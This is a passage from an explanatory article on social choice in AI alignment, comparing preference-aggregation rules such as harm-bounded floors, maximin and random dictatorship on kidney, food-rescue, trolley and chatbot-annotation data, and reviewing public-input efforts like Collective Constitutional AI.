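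Alice values a unit of length at 5 and a unit of politeness at 1. Bob values them at −3 and 2. With x units of length and y units of politeness, Alice's welfare is 5x + y and Bob's is −3x + 2y.

Real questions change several features at once, so the shape is usually not a square. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it always has flat sides and no dents. They also prove that it is symmetrical around the coin-tossing model, because a model that reverses every choice has exactly the opposite impact. Every point inside the shape corresponds to essentially one setting of the model's parameters. A model can only get close to points on the edge, because reaching them would require its scores to grow without limit.

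This simplifies the designer's problem. Welfare depends on a model's parameters in a complicated way, but it is a weighted sum of the model's impacts. The designer can find the best point in the shape first and then look for the model that produces it.

### Four rules, four points

Alice and Bob both like politeness, so under every rule in this table the assistant always gives the polite answer. The rules differ only in how often the assistant gives the long one.

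| Rule | Long answers | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100% | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Largest total with a floor of 0 | 83% | 4.33 | 0 | 4.33 |
| Maximin | 56% | 1.63 | 1.63 | 3.25 |
| Random dictatorship | 50% | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The total is 2x + 3y, so without a floor the assistant makes x as large as it can. A floor of 0 for Bob requires −3x + 2y to be at least 0, which cuts a corner off the square and lowers x to 2/3. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this rule harm-bounded alignment. A floor of 0 for everyone is always possible, because the coin-tossing model meets it. Maximin raises a common floor as high as possible.

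Random dictatorship gives the point halfway between Alice's favourite corner and Bob's. The developers can reach it without drawing lots, because a single model that gives the long answer half the time gives each person the same expected welfare as the draw would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can match the expected welfare of any random dictatorship, or come as close as we like.

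They also prove that a floor works like extra weight. The harm-bounded model maximises a weighted sum in which the people at their floors count for more. Here Bob's weight rises from 1 to 5/3. The extra 2/3 is also the amount the total falls when his floor rises by one unit. In general, each further unit added to a floor lowers the total by at least as much as the one before. When Bob's weight is 5/3, though, every value of x gives the same weighted sum, so the agent still needs the floor to choose x.

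If the training questions match those in deployment, a model trained with standard RLHF has the same effect as picking an annotator at random for each question and copying that annotator's choice, including any noise in it. Annotators with a weak preference give mixed answers, so they can gain influence by exaggerating and always picking the same side. If everyone exaggerates as much as possible, RLHF becomes random dictatorship.

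Pooling the answers also limits which preferences developers can reproduce. If developers know who gave each answer, they can reweight the answers so that RLHF reproduces any weighted average of people's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that developers who give everyone's answers equal weight on every question can exactly reproduce at most one set of preferences, whatever questions they ask.

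### Four sets of real choices

For the test on real data, Wojtowicz and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate each participant's weights from their own choices. The kidney data describe patients by five features, including years on the waiting list and years of life gained. The food data come from people involved in 412 Food Rescue, a programme that chooses who receives donated food, and include features such as poverty and distance. The trolley problems come from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment with 20 types of character. The language model answers come from Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries, and the researchers reduced them to 15 interpretable features.

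The table shows how much lower average welfare is under random dictatorship than under the model that maximises it. A majority margin of 66 points means people split 83 to 17.

| Choices between | Answers used | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | About 400 per person | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Language model answers | 2,387 people, at least 20 each | 60 points | 26.0% |
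| Food recipients | 19 people, 45 each | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley groups | 100 to 500 per person | 41 points | 41.8% |

On these data, random dictatorship achieves between 58% and 84% of the maximum possible welfare, and it achieves more when people agree more. The worst cases, where it loses almost everything, did not occur, which narrows the dispute about how much welfare we lose by choosing a rule that gives people no reason to lie. A loss of 42% is still large, but the comparison favours the welfare-maximising model because it assumes that everyone would answer that model honestly, even though they could gain by exaggerating. No one in these datasets had a reason to lie to any of the four rules, so we can't tell from these results how often people would.

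The 19 people in the food data mostly agreed on which way each feature should count, yet random dictatorship lost more there than on the language model answers, where people often disagreed about the direction. People who agree on the direction can still make different choices. For example, two people who both favour poor recipients and nearby ones can disagree about a very poor recipient who lives far away. Nineteen people are too few to represent a wider population well. If the participants are a random sample, the expected loss from using them in place of everyone shrinks only with the square root of their number.

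The averages don't show that some people lose under each method. On the language model answers, some annotators would have been better off with a coin flip than with the welfare-maximising model, and some would have been better off with one than with RLHF or random dictatorship. The differences between annotators grew when the researchers made everyone's choices less noisy. With less noise, random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly than the other two methods in all four datasets.

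Harm-bounded alignment kept every annotator at or above the chosen floor, and average welfare fell further as the floor rose. Most of this loss came from a small number of annotators whose preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's. Removing one of them from the data made everyone else better off.

A supporter of floors can say of this result that only a few people needed protection, while a critic can say that a few people with unusual tastes made more than two thousand others worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues provide mathematics for both positions. Besides floors, they describe a limit on how much any one person's preferences may reduce other people's welfare, which lowers that person's relative weight. They also describe a compromise called public spirit, in which people accept a personal loss if the average gain is large enough. In the example, the option with the largest total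 leaves Bob with a loss of 1 and gives an average welfare of 2.5, so he would accept it if he cared about the average at least 0.4 times as much as about himself. The data don't determine which of these limits a designer should adopt.

"Harm" also has a narrow meaning here. Participants' welfare measures how well the model's choices match their opinions, so a person with negative welfare disagrees with many of those choices but may not have suffered any other loss. The participants weren't the patients waiting for kidneys or the pedestrians in front of the trolley. The study is good evidence about how rules divide influence over a shared model, but it doesn't show how much others would have to give up to protect someone like Cleo from bankruptcy, and its floors apply only to averages over many choices.

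### Does it matter that utilities are linear?

A weighted sum of features can't capture diminishing returns, for example if the tenth year on a waiting list matters less than the first. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore added the square of each feature and repeated the analysis. The squares clearly improved predictions only in the kidney data, where they helped for 56 of 77 people and raised average accuracy from 87.8% to 89.1%. The table shows how much welfare would be lost if a model ignored the squares when they matter.

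| Choices between | Accuracy of the linear model on new choices | Welfare lost by ignoring the squares |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 87.8% | 1.1% |
| Food recipients | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| Language model answers | 74.5% | 4.0% |
| Trolley groups | 60.1% | 1.7% |

So this kind of curvature makes little difference. The accuracy figures are a bigger concern, especially for the trolley problems. There, the linear model had a log loss of 1.005, on a measure of error that penalizes confident mistakes. Calling every choice fifty-fifty would score 0.693, which is better. When the researchers split each person's trolley answers in half and used each half to estimate how much people's participation affected one another, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.08. Errors this large can make people look more divided than they are, so part of the 41.8% loss may come from poor estimates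 rather than real disagreement.

The kidney data are much more reliable. When people saw the same pair of patients again, they made the same choice 93.1% of the time, compared with 68% for chatbot answers judged three days apart. The linear model predicted 89.9% of the repeated kidney choices. People seem to have fairly stable preferences when they compare a few concrete facts. This weakens the claim that annotators often have no preferences to measure, but doesn't refute it for open-ended answers about values, where that worry was greatest.

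The guarantees also require the features to stay fixed. The theorems apply exactly if developers train only a final layer on top of fixed features. They hold only approximately if training changes how the model represents answers, or if the features leave out something people care about. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not claim that 15 features are enough for a real chatbot.

### Whose scale did the study use?

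To average people's welfare, Wojtowicz and colleagues had to put it on a common scale. They used the size of the weights from each person's Bradley–Terry fit, so people who chose more consistently counted for more. Their fitting method also pulls everyone's weights towards zero, and it does so more strongly for people who gave fewer answers. An annotator with 20 answers will therefore tend to count for less than one with 200 who has the same preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not describe a correction for this.

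The example shows what a change of scale can do. Here we double both of Bob's numbers.

| Rule | Long answers before | Long answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100% | 0% |
| Largest total with a floor of 0 | 83% | 40% |
| Maximin | 56% | 64% |
| Random dictatorship | 50% | 50% |

The choice that gives the largest total welfare moves from one extreme to the other. The change is smaller under the harm-bounded rule, because the assistant has to stop when Alice's welfare reaches 0. Only random dictatorship is unaffected by the scale. If Bob is lying about the doubling, he gains under the harm-bounded rule, where his true welfare rises from 0 to 2.6 and Alice's falls from 4.33 to 0.

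This problem affects some of the study's results less than others. Whether someone does worse under a given model than under a coin toss doesn't depend on that person's scale, because rescaling multiplies their gain or loss by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign. The percentages of welfare lost and the choice of which model maximises welfare do depend on the scale, so the study doesn't resolve the dispute about comparing people's gains.

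### Whose answers do developers collect?

The number of answers developers collect from each person also affects how well the model represents that person. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who can afford human answers to only some questions and lets an AI system guess the rest. The paper scores each person by how accurately the resulting training data reflect that person's preferences, then combines the scores with a formula that can range from a plain average to something close to maximin.

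A developer who maximises average accuracy can provably leave one group badly represented, even when the budget could have met every group's minimum. This can happen because the developer spends the budget wherever the guesses are worst, even if they are only slightly worse there. Giving the neglected group more weight can fix this. One test gave priority to a chosen group and to the people whom the data represented worst. True answers to 20% of the questions closed 75–86% of the average gap between a model trained only on guesses and one trained only on true answers. The test used artificial profiles with synthetic preferences, so the figures may not carry over to real annotators.

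A maximin goal doesn't need a disputed scale here, because a wrong prediction about Alice and a wrong prediction about Bob are errors of the same kind. The goal helps developers find out what everyone wants, but they still have to decide what to do when Alice and Bob want different things.

### What developers have done with public input

Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that whoever sets the weights and floors has power over everyone else, and that RLHF already gives this power to whoever picks the annotators. They leave open who should have it. Some developers have tried giving part of it to the public.

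In Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in October 2023, members of the public proposed and voted on the principles in a model's constitution, the written list that an AI system uses to judge the model's answers during training. Anthropic usually writes this list itself. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the public process as a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose would govern the model. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles.

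That result is encouraging about the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the process treated participants fairly. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process had no formal guarantees and did not draw on established results from social choice theory. So there was no proof that it would protect a minority or resist tactical voting.

The earlier problems with voting issue by issue apply here too. Principles interact, so someone may want "always answer fully" only if "refuse dangerous requests" also passes. A group that loses every vote has no guaranteed minimum. Whoever selects and words the proposals also influences the result in ways the votes don't show.

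OpenAI funded several experiments in collective decision-making through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists three problems with them: opinions changed often, the participants weren't a neutral sample, and views on polarising issues were hard to combine. A better aggregation rule could help only with the last problem, since it can't supply the opinions of people who never took part. The participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey were closer to advisers than to voters, since the company decided which of its written rules to change.

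The same survey of research concludes that efforts to make alignment more democratic do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted. That may be slightly unfair to OpenAI, which did change some rules. But a developer that decides for itself which public views to accept has not committed to any of the rules that bargaining or social choice theorists defend.

Minorities can also lose influence before anyone votes. A developer may use a language model to summarise written comments from thousands of people. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues, who found that such summaries systematically under-represent minority views and vary with the order of the comments. If an opinion is missing from the summary, a proportional veto or a careful vote can't protect it.

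*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a way to keep such disagreements visible in the constitutions of sovereign models, which countries develop for their own use. Citizens would draft, test and revise the document over time, and each provision would be labeled settled, contested or underdetermined. For Alice and Bob, politeness would be settled and length contested. The labels would at least stop the developers from presenting a narrow majority's view as everyone's. But the assistant still has to send either a long answer or a short one, so a contested provision also needs a rule for deciding, such as a floor, a lottery or a vote.

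The proposal also addresses people who take part in bad faith. In a computer simulation, the process withstood bad faith from half of the citizens, as long as 75% of the deliberative body's members had good intentions. Simulated citizens do only what researchers program them to do, so this is weaker evidence than a trial with real people who want to disrupt the process. The result also depends on who sits on the deliberative body, which gives a well-organised group a reason to seek seats there instead of flooding the public consultation.
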